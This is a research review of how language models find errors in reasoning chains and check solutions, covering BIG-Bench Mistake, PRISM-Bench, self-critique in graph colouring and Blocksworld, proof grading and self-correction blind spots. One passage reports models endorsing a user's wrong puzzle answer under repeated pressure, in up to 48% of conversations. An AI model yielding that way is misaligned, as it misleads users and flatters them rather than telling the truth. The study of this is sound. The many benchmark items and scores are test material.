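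A step such as "Since Ana is from Oslo, she drinks coffee" may be false only because it relies on an earlier mistake, and careful people could disagree about whether to mark it. Scoring only the first error avoids this disagreement, so Tyen and colleagues had their annotators stop at the first bad step when they built BIG-Bench Mistake.

Some newer work includes the rule in the prompt. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 grades solutions to mathematics problems and is instructed not to count valid reasoning from an earlier wrong result as an error. Scoring this way leaves a second, unrelated mistake later in the chain unrecorded.

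### BIG-Bench Mistake

PaLM 2 wrote the 2,186 reasoning chains in BIG-Bench Mistake, with one step per line. Their average length across the five tasks ranges from 5.0 steps for arithmetic to 24.5 for Dyck languages, the bracket-closing task.

For every task except Dyck languages, at least three people read each chain, and the majority verdict became the label. The annotators agreed almost perfectly, with a Krippendorff's alpha (similar to Cohen's kappa, but allowing more than two annotators) of 0.979 to 0.998. They had no special expertise, but they saw the correct answer to each problem, which makes checking easier. For Dyck languages, a program worked out the correct version of each step and compared it with PaLM 2's.

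Tyen and colleagues then tested five models with three kinds of prompt, each containing three worked examples. In the first, the model sees the whole chain and gives the number of the first wrong step. In the second, it answers yes or no to whether each step is correct, and the first "no" gives the location. The third also goes step by step, but uses the most compute because the model writes out its reasoning about each step before its verdict. GPT-4 scored as follows.

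| Task | Whole chain | Yes or no per step | Reasoning per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 35.0% | 44.3% | 34.0% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 62.3% | 65.3% | 90.7% |
| Logical deduction | 40.7% | 67.7% | 10.3% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 44.0% | 42.7% | 41.0% |
| Dyck languages | 17.1% | 44.3% | 41.0% |
| Average | 39.8% | 52.9% | 43.4% |

The 52.9% was the highest overall score of any model. Reasoning about each step greatly improved scores on tracking, where PaLM 2's score also doubled, from 28.0% to 55.7%. On the other four tasks, GPT-4 scored lower with the extra reasoning than with a plain yes or no, and its score on logical deduction fell sharply.

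Tyen and colleagues also trained a small version of PaLM 2 to judge steps, each time training it on four of the tasks and testing it on the fifth. It beat the large version's whole-chain scores on four of the five tasks, but those were often the large version's worst scores. Against the large version's best prompt for each task, it won on three, and on logical deduction it scored 6% to the large version's 38%.

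### How false alarms add up

A checker that examines every step has many chances to be wrong about a sound one. If it wrongly rejects a sound step with probability f, and its verdicts are independent, it flags a correct chain of n steps with probability

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

A model that wrongly flags 5% of correct steps will flag 23% of correct five-step chains and 64% of correct 20-step chains.

False alarms also make errors harder to locate in flawed chains. To locate an error at step k, the checker has to accept the k − 1 sound steps before it and then flag the bad one. If it flags a sound step with probability f and a bad step with probability d, it succeeds with probability (1 − f)^(k−1) × d. With f at 5% and d at 90%, it locates an error at step 15 only 44% of the time.

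Tyen and colleagues suspected this mechanism, and GPT-4's results on the long Dyck chains fit it well. The bottom row below is recalculated for a hypothetical test in which half the chains are error-free.

| GPT-4 on Dyck languages | Whole chain | Yes or no per step | Reasoning per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-free chains accepted | 98% | 79% | 14% |
| Flawed chains with the right step named | 7% | 41% | 44% |
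| Score on the actual test | 17% | 44% | 41% |
| Score if half the chains were error-free | 53% | 60% | 29% |

For chains of average length, accepting 79% of error-free chains implies a false-alarm rate of about 1% per step, and accepting 14% implies about 8%. These percentages are rough because the step-by-step tests seem to have included only about 30 error-free Dyck chains, but the drop from 79% to 14% is far too large to be due to chance.

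The drop barely affects scores on the actual test. Tyen and colleagues chose their samples so that 85% of the chains had wrong answers, to make the best use of their annotators' time. About nine in ten of the tested chains contain a mistake, so a checker loses very little by rejecting sound chains. The two step-by-step methods are three points apart on the test as built and 31 points apart on the balanced version. But the balanced version has its own bias, since the whole-chain prompt would score 53% on it mostly by approving everything. A single score is therefore misleading whichever mix a test uses.

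The same skew affects another measure in the paper, which is based on whether a flagged chain has a wrong answer, regardless of where the error is. A checker that flags every chain scores 78 out of 100. PaLM 2 scored lower in 14 of its 15 combinations of task and prompt.

False alarms can't explain most of GPT-4's drop on logical deduction, from 67.7% to 10.3%. Of the 300 chains, 294 are flawed, and a false alarm in a flawed chain still flags the chain. If false alarms were the cause, GPT-4's score on the measure that ignores location would have stayed near 78. It was 24, about what a checker would get by flagging one chain in seven. So for most chains GPT-4 either approved every step or failed to give a usable verdict. The second seems more likely, because a model that approved nearly everything should also have approved some of the six sound chains, and GPT-4 got all six wrong.

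False alarms can also multiply in systems that label every step. The checker in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) marks steps that depend on a bad statement as propagated errors. In one chain, it wrongly flagged an early statement, then flagged many later steps that depended on it. It caught 87% of the errors in that chain, but only 60% of the steps it flagged were actually errors.

### Redoing the step before looking at it

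A different prompt nearly doubled GPT-4's score on the arithmetic chains, from 42.7% to 83.0%. In *LLMs can Find Mathematical Reasoning Mistakes by Pedagogical Chain-of-Thought*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2024) split the check of each step into two stages. First, GPT-4 receives only the problem and the earlier steps, and predicts the concepts, approach and calculations of the next step. Then it receives the step itself and compares it with the prediction on each of these three points. A contradiction on any of them marks the step as wrong. The three points come from Bloom's taxonomy, a scheme that teachers use to describe levels of learning.

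The educational theory seems to have contributed little. SelfCheck, an earlier method that also regenerates a step and compares the two versions, scored 81.0% on the same chains. In a trial on a quarter of the data, removing either the part about concepts or the part about approach lowered accuracy by 1.3 points, while removing the part about calculations lowered it from 90.7% to 28.0%. When Jiang and colleagues merged the two stages, so that GPT-4 could see the step while predicting it, accuracy on the full set fell from 83.0% to 74.3%. GPT-4 apparently checked calculations better when it had first done them itself without seeing the step.

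*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a prompt template for BIG-Bench Mistake that includes an instruction not to solve the problem. This common instruction keeps the model focused on checking, but it seems unwise because it may also discourage the work that makes checking reliable.

The method helped much less on harder mathematics. On 300 solutions to competition problems, averaging about 12 steps, GPT-4's score rose from 33.3% to 45.3%. The next line of such a solution is hard to predict, and there is often more than one good option, so a mismatch is weaker evidence that the step is wrong.

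### Reasoning models on the same chains

In February 2026, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata gave BIG-Bench Mistake to a range of reasoning models without worked examples (*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*). The models scored far higher than GPT-4's whole-chain results, which the paper reports alongside theirs. The table below instead uses GPT-4's scores with the best prompt for each task, which is a fairer comparison.

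| Task | GPT-4, best prompt | QwQ-32B | gpt-oss-120b | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck languages | 44.3% | 66.7% | 73.5% | 88.7% |
| Logical deduction | 67.7% | 66.9% | 78.3% | 82.7% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 44.0% | 90.3% | 90.7% | 91.0% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 90.7% | 94.6% | 92.0% | 92.0% |
| Word sorting | 44.3% | 53.2% | 50.7% | 64.3% |

OpenAI's o3 averages 83.7%. The general claim in the original paper's title, that language models cannot find reasoning errors, fairly described the models of 2023 but no longer holds. On short, puzzle-like chains with clear-cut mistakes, a good reasoning model now finds the first error most of the time, in one pass and without special prompting.

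Some of these scores may be close to the highest possible. At least 17 of the arithmetic chains have a wrong answer but no marked mistake. If each of them does contain a mistake, a perfect checker would disagree with those labels and score at most about 94%. Several reasoning models of very different sizes score between 90% and 91.4% on this task, as one would expect if most of the remaining disagreements were due to wrong labels.

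Training a model to reason at length does not guarantee that it will locate first errors well. R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's chains, located only 25.0% of first errors in logical deduction, below GPT-4's whole-chain score. Two versions of one 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model allow a cleaner comparison. The thinking version outscores the ordinary one by 38% to 15% on Dyck languages, 77% to 57% on logical deduction and 51% to 3% on word sorting. The two score within a point of each other on arithmetic and tracking. The ordinary version's 76% on arithmetic is far above GPT-4's 44%, so ordinary models have improved as well.

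PaLM 2 wrote every chain in the test, so the results show only that these models can find another model's errors. Von Recum and colleagues nevertheless take the results as a sign of emerging self-reflection, the ability of models to identify their own errors. The published scores also combine sound and flawed chains, so they don't show whether o3 raises fewer false alarms than GPT-4 did. Logical deduction has only six sound chains, so a checker could reject all of them and still get 98%. The chains and their labels have also been public for years, and some may have entered the newer models' training data.

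Models do worst on word sorting. Chain length doesn't explain this well, since Dyck chains are about twice as long and o3 does well on them. The labels may be partly responsible. In the "hypochlorite" example, the marked mistake is only an omission that the chain's last line corrects. The annotators had written guidelines, and GPT-4 had three worked examples of what counted as a mistake. The reasoning models had neither, so they may have noticed such an omission and judged it harmless. Putting the guidelines in the prompt would be an easy way to test this. The task also depends on comparing individual letters, which is hard for a model that reads text in tokens. That could explain errors both in PaLM 2's sorting and in the checking.

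Newer models still struggle with messier material, such as failed runs by AI agents. *CatchBench* (2026) asks models to name the decisive mistake in these runs. GPT-5.5 named the right step in 45% of them, and the later GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 also missed about half. The models saw at most 1,500 characters of each step, so in some runs the evidence may have been cut off. Even so, o3's scores on BIG-Bench Mistake don't show how well a model will find the mistake in a long record of real work.

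### Visual puzzles with planted errors

*PRISM-Bench* (Qian, Wan and Zhao, 2025) extends the task to visual puzzles. The 1,027 puzzles come from materials for the Chinese civil service exam. In some, the solver must choose the figure that continues a series or the flat net that folds into a given box. OpenAI's o3 rewrote the published solution to each puzzle as numbered steps, then corrupted one randomly chosen step in one of 24 ways and rewrote the later steps to fit. A program confirmed that the wording of the steps before the error had not changed.

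In the latest version of the paper, Claude Opus 4.5 does best of 23 models, locating 60.9% of the errors. The open model Gemma 3 27B locates 60.5%, o3 52.1%, and the weakest model 17.5%. With 1,027 puzzles, the margin of error is about three points, so the ranking at the top is unreliable. The 23 models do not include the strongest ones of late 2026.

Models were better at locating an error when a single step was clearly wrong by itself. On average, they located 57.8% of unwarranted extrapolations and 57.0% of premature conclusions, but only 37.6% of errors in which every step was right except the final deduction. In one such chain, the steps correctly sort six figures into symmetric and asymmetric ones and then pick the wrong answer option. Qwen 3.5 placed the error in the sorting and wrongly labeled one of the asymmetric figures symmetric. Qian and colleagues often saw models detect a wrong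 ending but then attribute the error to an earlier step that was correct.

Gemma's accuracy falls from 68.4% when the error is at step 2 to 32.8% when it is at step 6. If false alarms alone caused this drop, the formula above would put the false-alarm rate at about 17% per step. The true rate may be lower, because some kinds of error that are harder to spot probably also tend to come late.

The hardest category, at 28.7%, was steps in the wrong order, though it is debatable whether that is always an error. Inserted irrelevant steps are debatable too, since they can be true and valid and still count as the planted mistake. When the corruption removes a necessary step, the error is an omission, so the choice of which step to mark as wrong is partly a convention.

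Professional annotators audited the data by marking the first error in 473 chains, and they chose the intended step in 438 of them (92.6%). In 31 of the 35 disagreements, the annotator picked a later step, where the consequences of the error became visible, and the researchers kept their own label. So people, too, sometimes mark a consequence of an error instead of the error itself. Comparing the 92.6% with Claude's 60.9% would be unfair because the annotators also checked the correct version of each solution, and someone who has read both versions can find the error by looking for the first difference.

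In the main test, the models had to name the first incorrect step without writing out any reasoning beforehand. Qian and colleagues say that allowing reasoning makes only a marginal difference, but their detailed results for five models contradict this. With reasoning, Kimi-VL's score rose from 18.3% to 39.7% and Llama 3.2's from 20.2% to 34.4%, while Qwen 2.5's fell from 56.8% to 36.1%. Allowing reasoning might therefore change the ranking considerably.

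### Planted errors and natural ones

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) tests how well people check model reasoning. It uses planted errors because natural ones are hard to control when the same problem has to appear in several formats. BIG-Bench Mistake instead uses errors that PaLM 2 made itself.

A model usually makes a mistake because something in the problem misled it, and a similar model checking the chain may be misled in the same way. Planted errors don't arise this way, so they may be easier to find than natural ones. They could also be harder to find, because o3 was instructed to make the rest of each corrupted chain coherent, which removes the contradictions that often reveal a real mistake. PRISM-Bench also has no sound chains, so although a model can answer that nothing is wrong, as Kimi-VL did on 58% of the puzzles, the test cannot measure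 how often a checker rejects good reasoning.

Models might also recognize planted text by its style. Qian and colleagues think they don't, because o3 wrote both the sound and the corrupted steps, and because o3 did worse than Claude and Gemma at finding its own corruptions. This evidence is reassuring but not conclusive, because o3 adapted the sound steps from a published solution and invented the corrupted ones, so their styles could still differ.

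The gap also matters for training. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) tests models separately on planted errors and on the kind of mistakes they make themselves, and concludes that training on planted errors does not produce self-correction. O3 scored 83.7% on PaLM 2's natural errors and 52.1% on planted ones, but these scores can't show which kind is harder, because the first test is in words and the second depends on reading pictures.

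### Solving a puzzle and checking a solution

In PRISM-Bench, how well a model solves puzzles is only weakly related to how well it finds errors. Across the 23 models, the rank correlation between the two scores is 0.32, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. Llama 4 Scout ranks fourth at solving (with each type of puzzle weighted equally) but twentieth at finding errors. Gemma ranks last at solving but second at finding errors.

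| Model | Puzzles solved | Errors located, all puzzles | Errors located, solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.3% | 60.9% | 58.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21.0% | 60.5% | 59.7% |
| Qwen 3.5-VL 9B | 36.3% | 58.6% | 60.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.3% | 53.2% | 58.5% |
| o3 | 28.8% | 52.1% | 55.7% |

The last two columns have similar values, so answering a puzzle correctly hardly seems to help a model check a solution to it. Qian and colleagues conclude that the two abilities are largely separate.

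But these models could barely solve the puzzles. With four options, guessing gets about 25%, and no model got more than 36.3%. If Claude guessed whenever it didn't know the answer, it solved only about 70 of the 311 puzzles it got right, and the "solved" column consists mostly of lucky guesses. The solving scores are also so close together that sampling error alone would change much of the ranking, which pulls any correlation towards zero. The results do show that a model can find errors in solutions to puzzles it can't solve, as Gemma does. That makes sense, because checking whether a figure has two axes of symmetry is easier than discovering that symmetry is the rule. But the results are weak evidence about whether a model that solves puzzles reliably would also check them reliably.

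### Numbered steps and a model's own errors

In BIG-Bench Mistake and PRISM-Bench, most models check text that another model wrote. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) instead asked eight open models, with 3 to 120 billion parameters, to find the first error in their own wrong solutions to mathematics, science and commonsense problems.

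Each model wrote its solution one step at a time, with each step limited to a single observation, calculation or deduction. The researchers then told the model that its answer was wrong and asked where the reasoning first failed. In the structured condition, the steps were numbered and the model gave the number of the first wrong step. In the comparison condition, the model saw the same text as one continuous solution and quoted the words where the error began.

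| | Numbered steps | Continuous text |
|---|---|---|
| Located at or before the first error | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Answer unusable | 0.8% | 26.9% |

Nearly all of the 18-point difference comes from the second row. Models often misquoted their own text, and a quotation that doesn't match the text can't locate an error. Among usable answers, about 66% were at or before the first error with numbered steps and 65% without. On solutions where both answers were usable, models with at least 14 billion parameters pointed too late in 25% of cases with numbered steps and 30% without, a real but modest difference. Smaller models showed no clear improvement. Numbering steps is still worth doing because it takes almost no effort and eliminates failed quotations, but it mainly helps models report an error's location rather than find it.

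"At or before the first error" is also a generous standard. It suits the researchers' aim of cutting the solution off while it is still correct and letting the model continue from there. As a measure of localisation, however, it counts false alarms as correct, so a model that always answered "step 1" would score 100%. The larger models' answers do cluster around the right step.

Three Claude models judged which step was "the right step" here, and all three agreed on 68% of the solutions. Samanta and colleagues used the step chosen by at least two models as the reference, or the median of the three choices when all differed. They use this reference to compare the two conditions and don't treat it as the truth about where each error lies. With puzzles, a solver could have determined where the errors actually were.

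## How well language models judge whole solutions, including their own

Someone who wants to use a model's answer may only need to know whether to accept the solution, not which step is wrong. Papers on "verification" and "self-correction" cover four tasks: accepting or rejecting a final answer, judging whether another model's reasoning is sound, judging one's own reasoning, and repairing an error. A model can do well at one and badly at another. For example, it can correctly accept the finished Ana-Ben-Cal table but miss the gap in the six-line chain of reasoning behind it.

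### Is checking easier than solving?

Many self-correction methods assume that a model can check a solution more easily than it can produce one. For some puzzles this has a mathematical basis. In graph colouring, the solver colours the points of a network so that no two connected points match. With 17 points and three colours there are about 129 million possible colourings, but checking one takes just one comparison per connection. A finished logic grid is just as easy to check, because a checker can test the clues one at a time and each of the 35 wrong tables for Ana, Ben and Cal breaks at least one clue.

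The assumption that verifying is easier than generating has a different basis for different kinds of question. *The Future of Facts* (2026) distinguishes the computational gap between the two from a factual gap, where picking a name from a list is easier than remembering it, and an aesthetic gap, where someone can prefer better work than they can produce.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 open models on nine tasks, including Sudoku, mathematics and factual questions. One model solved each problem, and the same model or another judged whether the answer was correct. They measured the benefit of this judging by "verifier gain", the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right.

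Suppose a solver gets 50 of 100 problems right, and the verifier accepts 45 of the right answers and 15 of the wrong ones. Then 45 of the 60 accepted answers are right, or 75%, a gain of 25 points over the solver's 50%. A verifier that accepts everything has a gain of zero, but its accuracy is 90% if the solver is right 90% of the time. This is why Lu and colleagues don't rely on accuracy.

Gains were larger for Sudoku, formal logic problems and mathematics than for questions that depend on specialised or everyday knowledge. Checking the answer to a knowledge question takes much the same knowledge as producing it. The assumption that checking is easier than producing an answer therefore seems sound for puzzles, but it is unreliable for factual questions.

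In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models checked their own solutions to very hard mathematics problems. They consistently agreed with human graders on a larger share of steps than they had got right. A checker that approved every step would agree with the graders on exactly the steps that were right, so the result shows that the models did better than approving everything, but not that checking was easy for them.

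Checking a solution can at least take fewer tokens than writing one. *Variation in Verification* (2025) reports that GPT-4o achieved the same accuracy on 181 mathematics problems by checking a much smaller model's work as by solving the problems itself. It used an average of 193 tokens per prompt as a checker and 483 as a solver.

### Counting the clues that refute a claim

A puzzle's completed table is easy to check against the clues, but a single false claim, such as "Ben is from Lima", may be harder to reject because the checker has to combine several clues. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) defines the difficulty of checking a false claim about a puzzle as the smallest number of clues that together rule it out.

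| False claim | Clues needed | Refutation |
|---|---|---|
| Ana drinks coffee | 1 | She drinks tea. |
| Ben drinks coffee | 2 | The person from Oslo drinks coffee, and Ben is not from Oslo. |
| Ben is from Lima | 3 | Ana is not from Rome, so she would be from Oslo and drink coffee, but she drinks tea. |

Yang and colleagues asked eight models about puzzles in the ZebraLogic format, with extended reasoning switched off. A scripted user then insisted on a wrong answer in three messages in a row. The models ended up endorsing it in 6.4% of conversations when one clue refuted it and in 48.0% when the refutation needed 12 or 16 clues. Each of the 12 puzzles had both a one-clue question and a harder one, so the difference doesn't come from longer or more confusing puzzles. But questions whose wrong answers take many clues to refute are usually also harder to solve, so the clue count partly reflects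 the question's difficulty.

Most of the models that adopted the user's answer lacked a good answer of their own. On the harder questions, they adopted it in 35.5% of conversations about items they could rarely solve, compared with 3.5% of those about items they usually solved. This suggests that models often check a single claim by solving the puzzle, in which case checking isn't much easier than solving.

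Yang and colleagues also ran two of the models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, with maximum reasoning. Both solved at least 98% of the harder puzzle questions and never adopted the user's wrong answer. Without reasoning, they adopted it 19.2% and 12.5% of the time, respectively. Claude's improvement is less certain because some of its replies to the hardest items exceeded the 64,000-token limit and are missing from the results. In the conversations Claude completed under both settings, its rate of adopting the wrong answer fell from 7.8% to zero.

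### GPT-4 as its own checker

In early experiments, GPT-4 was poor at judging its own solutions. *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* (Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) tested the model on colouring 100 small graphs. GPT-4 checked each colouring and tried again whenever it found a fault, up to 15 times. Its accuracy fell from 16% to 1%. It produced a correct colouring for 40 of the graphs but never recognised one as correct. It usually rejected them by inventing a connection between two points of the same colour.

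*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) compared GPT-4's criticism of its own answers with criticism from a sound checker, a program whose verdicts are always right. The tasks included the Game of 24, Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld. Blocksworld is a planning task in which a hand rearranges stacks of blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same task with the familiar words disguised.

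| Task | One attempt | GPT-4 as critic | Sound checker reports first error | Sound checker, 15 separate attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% | 9% |

In the last column, GPT-4 received no feedback and answered the same prompt repeatedly until the checker accepted an answer. On graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, this worked as well as telling GPT-4 about its first error, so most of the improvement on those tasks came from extra guesses. Feedback did seem to help on Blocksworld.

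In a separate test of its verdicts on 500 colourings, GPT-4 rejected 95.8% of the correct ones, which explains why its own criticism did so much damage. It judged 72.4% of the colourings correctly, but 382 were wrong, so rejecting every colouring would have scored 76.4%. Stechly and colleagues argue that a task's mathematical complexity should make little difference to a model that mostly retrieves approximate answers from its training.

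Self-critique worked better in a later experiment. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, had Gemini 1.5 Pro check and revise its own Blocksworld plans. Accuracy rose from 49.8% to 89.3%, close to the 91.5% it reached with a sound checker. The checking prompt told the model to look up the conditions for each move, check that they held, and write down the resulting position.

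These instructions mattered a great deal. On problems with up to seven blocks, Bohnet and colleagues removed parts of the prompt one after another.

| Checking prompt | First plan | After up to ten rounds of self-critique |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of the task and three-part check of each move | 55.7% | 79.5% |
| No rules | 56.0% | 74.4% |
| No rules or three-part check | 55.2% | 64.0% |
| Only a general request to verify the plan | 56.1% | 57.5% |

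Self-critique barely helped when the prompt made only the general request, so prompts may have caused some of the failures that earlier work blamed on models. The 89.3% result relied on a little outside help, because the prompt included eight worked checks whose verdicts agreed with a validation program. That result also used a majority vote over five critiques. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 68.0% to 89.5% without the worked checks.

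The 2024 finding that self-critique usually makes answers worse therefore no longer holds generally. Bohnet and colleagues' models also date from 2024, so the reversal is due as much to better prompts as to better models. But Bohnet and colleagues didn't repeat the Game of 24 or graph colouring tests. The advice to use a sound checker whenever one exists still holds. On a test set with up to seven blocks, Gemini scored 92.7% with a sound checker and 79.5% with its own critiques. On Mystery Blocksworld, the two methods scored almost the same, about 37%, presumably because the model seldom found a correct plan for any checker to accept.

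### Grading proofs

Proofs in ordinary language have no such program to check them. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) asked six models to accept or reject olympiad proofs that people had already graded. Two of them, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were among the strongest then available, and the other four were smaller open models. The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of valid proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected. A model that accepts every proof scores 50%.

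Balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller models more often changed their verdict when they graded the same proof three times. They also accepted flawed proofs more often, by an average of 13.3 points, but rejected valid proofs at about the same rate as the stronger models. On graph colouring, by contrast, GPT-4 rejected nearly everything.

Naik and colleagues found that graders commonly missed errors in two ways: repeating the flawed argument and agreeing with it, or supplying a missing justification themselves and accepting the proof as if the writer had included it. A grader with the second habit would also accept "Ben is not from Oslo, so Cal is". Naik and colleagues made use of this habit in one of their prompts by instructing the model to repair the proof first and then reject it if the repair was more than trivial.

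No single prompt caught every error; the strictest found 108 of 140. Together, 12 prompts found all but a few, but they also rejected many valid proofs. Naik and colleagues then built a panel that grades each proof 12 times and accepts it if at least eight gradings pass it. On one set of proofs, the panel raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%, about the level of the stronger models. However, the panel needs 12 calls per proof. Small models can be good graders, but the stronger models were tested without a panel, so the result doesn't show that model size no longer matters.

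When a prompt demanded strict step-by-step grading, models rejected many valid proofs, and GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy fell by 27.3%. Step-by-step checking helped in Blocksworld, where the current position determines whether a move is legal. In a proof, however, an apparent gap may disappear once the reader sees the whole argument.

### Another model's reasoning and a model's own

For RiddleBench, Halder and colleagues asked the reasoning model QwQ-32B to judge reasoning that had led to wrong answers, some from DeepSeek-R1 and some from QwQ itself.

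| QwQ's task | Cases | Right | Wrong | Ran out of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between a right and a wrong answer | 645 | 32.4% | 12.6% | 55.0% |
| Judge DeepSeek-R1's flawed reasoning | 648 | 44.1% | 45.2% | 10.6% |
| Reconsider flawed reasoning it had accepted | 273 | 4.4% | 44.3% | 51.3% |
| Judge its own flawed reasoning | 768 | 17.3% | 67.7% | 14.9% |

QwQ rejected 44.1% of flawed reasoning chains, which Halder and colleagues call no better than a coin toss. Whether that is right depends on how often QwQ also rejects sound chains, and they don't report testing this. If it rejected only 5% of sound chains, a rejection would be useful evidence that a chain is flawed.

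The 8,192-token limit also lowers QwQ's scores, especially when it has to choose between two answers. When it finished that task, it chose correctly 72% of the time. But the limit explains little of the difference between how QwQ judges DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and how it judges its own. Among completed verdicts, QwQ rejected 49% of DeepSeek-R1's flawed chains and 20% of its own.

Halder and colleagues attribute this difference to self-confirmation bias, but puzzle difficulty is a simpler explanation for at least part of it. QwQ had, by definition, failed every puzzle for which its own flawed chains were used, while it could probably solve some of the puzzles that DeepSeek-R1 had failed. Having the two models judge each other's errors on puzzles that both had failed would separate bias from difficulty. Because there was only one evaluator, the result is also weak evidence about other models.

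Lu and colleagues found a similar pattern across many more models. Gains were smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked answers from a different model family. Models were also more likely to accept a wrong answer if its solution resembled their own. In two Qwen families, reasoning training made models more likely to accept their own wrong answers but better at checking other families' answers.

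One reason may be that reasoning models already check their work as they write. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions but only 1–2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Any error left in a Qwen3 solution has probably survived one check by the same model, so a second check is unlikely to find it. The older warning against relying on a model to approve its own finished answers therefore still seems reasonable for these reasoning models, although none had more than 72 billion parameters.

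*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tested whether models recognise bad reasoning they wrote on purpose. In the "right for the wrong reason" test, a model gives a right answer with a deliberately flawed explanation, then judges whether its output fits that description. The score corrects for chance, so guessing gives 0 and perfect agreement gives 1. Ten models averaged 0.58. GPT-4o scored 1.00, Gemini 3 Pro 0.90, Claude Opus 4.5 0.33 and GPT-5 −0.05.

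These results don't show that GPT-4o is the best judge of reasoning, because the test measures agreement between a model's two roles and has no outside verdict on the explanation. GPT-5 may have missed flaws in its explanations, or it may have correctly judged that they had none. A model that tends to answer "yes" can also score well without examining anything, and Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they haven't fully separated this tendency from consistency.

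The same tendency could help explain their other main result, that models with higher consistency over the whole set of tests made more mistakes of a kind doctors had identified in medical answers. A model that readily approves what it reads might both score higher on consistency and make more of these mistakes. The link also rests on only ten models, and within a single model, consistency on a medical concept didn't predict mistakes on that concept.

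### The same error in a different place

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, avoided the problem of comparing different errors by using the same one twice. The error appears either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own answer, and the model then continues. In the simplest example, the question is 1 + 1 and the planted answer is 3. Tsui defines the "self-correction blind spot" as

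1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's own) / (accuracy when it is the user's)

If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error and 20% of the time after its own, its blind spot is 1 − 20/80, or 75%. Fourteen models without reasoning training had an average blind spot of 64.5%. They had the knowledge to correct many of the errors, because they corrected them when the user made them.

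Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. Words that introduce a correction, such as "wait" or "however", are rare in ordinary training examples but common in examples written by reasoning models. Training a small Llama model on 5,306 reasoning examples reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. Most reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and some corrected their own errors slightly more often than the user's. But a small Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's chains still had a 49% blind spot on the easiest questions.

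A model's blind spot for its own errors need not come from bias in its own favour. When the error is in a user's message, the model is expected to reply, but after writing "The answer is 3" itself, it can stop. Tsui notes that the design can't separate the effect of who made the error from the effect of where it appears in the conversation. Adding "Wait" keeps the model writing, but it also hints that something is wrong.

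The blind spot is also much larger for planted errors than the evidence on natural errors suggests. When Tsui showed models errors they had made and left uncorrected, presented as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, so they had the knowledge to catch at least that many. They may have lacked the ability to catch the rest, which would also fit QwQ's poor results on its own failed puzzles.

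Low blind spots in reasoning models are consistent with Lu and colleagues' finding that such models gain little from checking their own answers. Tsui measures whether a model corrects an error while it is still writing, whereas Lu and colleagues measure what a separate check adds afterwards, when the model may already have corrected the errors it could find.

### Repairing an error

Finding an error helps repair a solution only if the model can then do better. Tyen and colleagues tested this with the PaLM 2 chains in BIG-Bench Mistake, where they already knew the first wrong step. They kept everything before that step and had PaLM 2 rewrite the step, with some randomness, until it produced something different or had made eight attempts. PaLM 2 then completed the chain from the new step. They call this backtracking, and for comparison they also did it from randomly chosen steps.

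| Task | Wrong answers fixed, true location | Right answers lost, true location | Wrong answers fixed, random location | Right answers lost, random location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5% | 11.1% | 11.8% | 15.6% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 43.9% | 6.7% | 20.4% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 11.4% | 21.6% | 13.3% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 18.0% | 0.0% | 10.6% | 8.9% |
| Dyck languages | 18.1% | 6.8% | 5.2% | 15.9% |

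On most tasks, PaLM 2 corrected about twice as many wrong answers when given the error's true location as when given a random one, and on Dyck languages it corrected more than three times as many. It could therefore repair some errors that it was poor at finding. But most wrong answers stayed wrong, so the title's claim that models can correct errors when given the location holds for only a minority of these chains.

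Right answers could be lost because some came by luck from flawed chains, and redoing the flawed step can change the answer. The loss rates are imprecise, since the 6.7% for tracking, for example, is only three of 45 chains.

Whether backtracking improves overall accuracy depends on how often the model was right initially. On the tracking task, Tyen and colleagues calculate that a starting accuracy of 50% would rise to 68.6%, but one of 99% would fall to 92.8%. The second figure is probably too low, because it is based on the assumption that a model with 99% accuracy reaches its right answers through flawed chains as often as PaLM 2 did. If more of its chains were sound, backtracking from true error locations would leave those chains unchanged.

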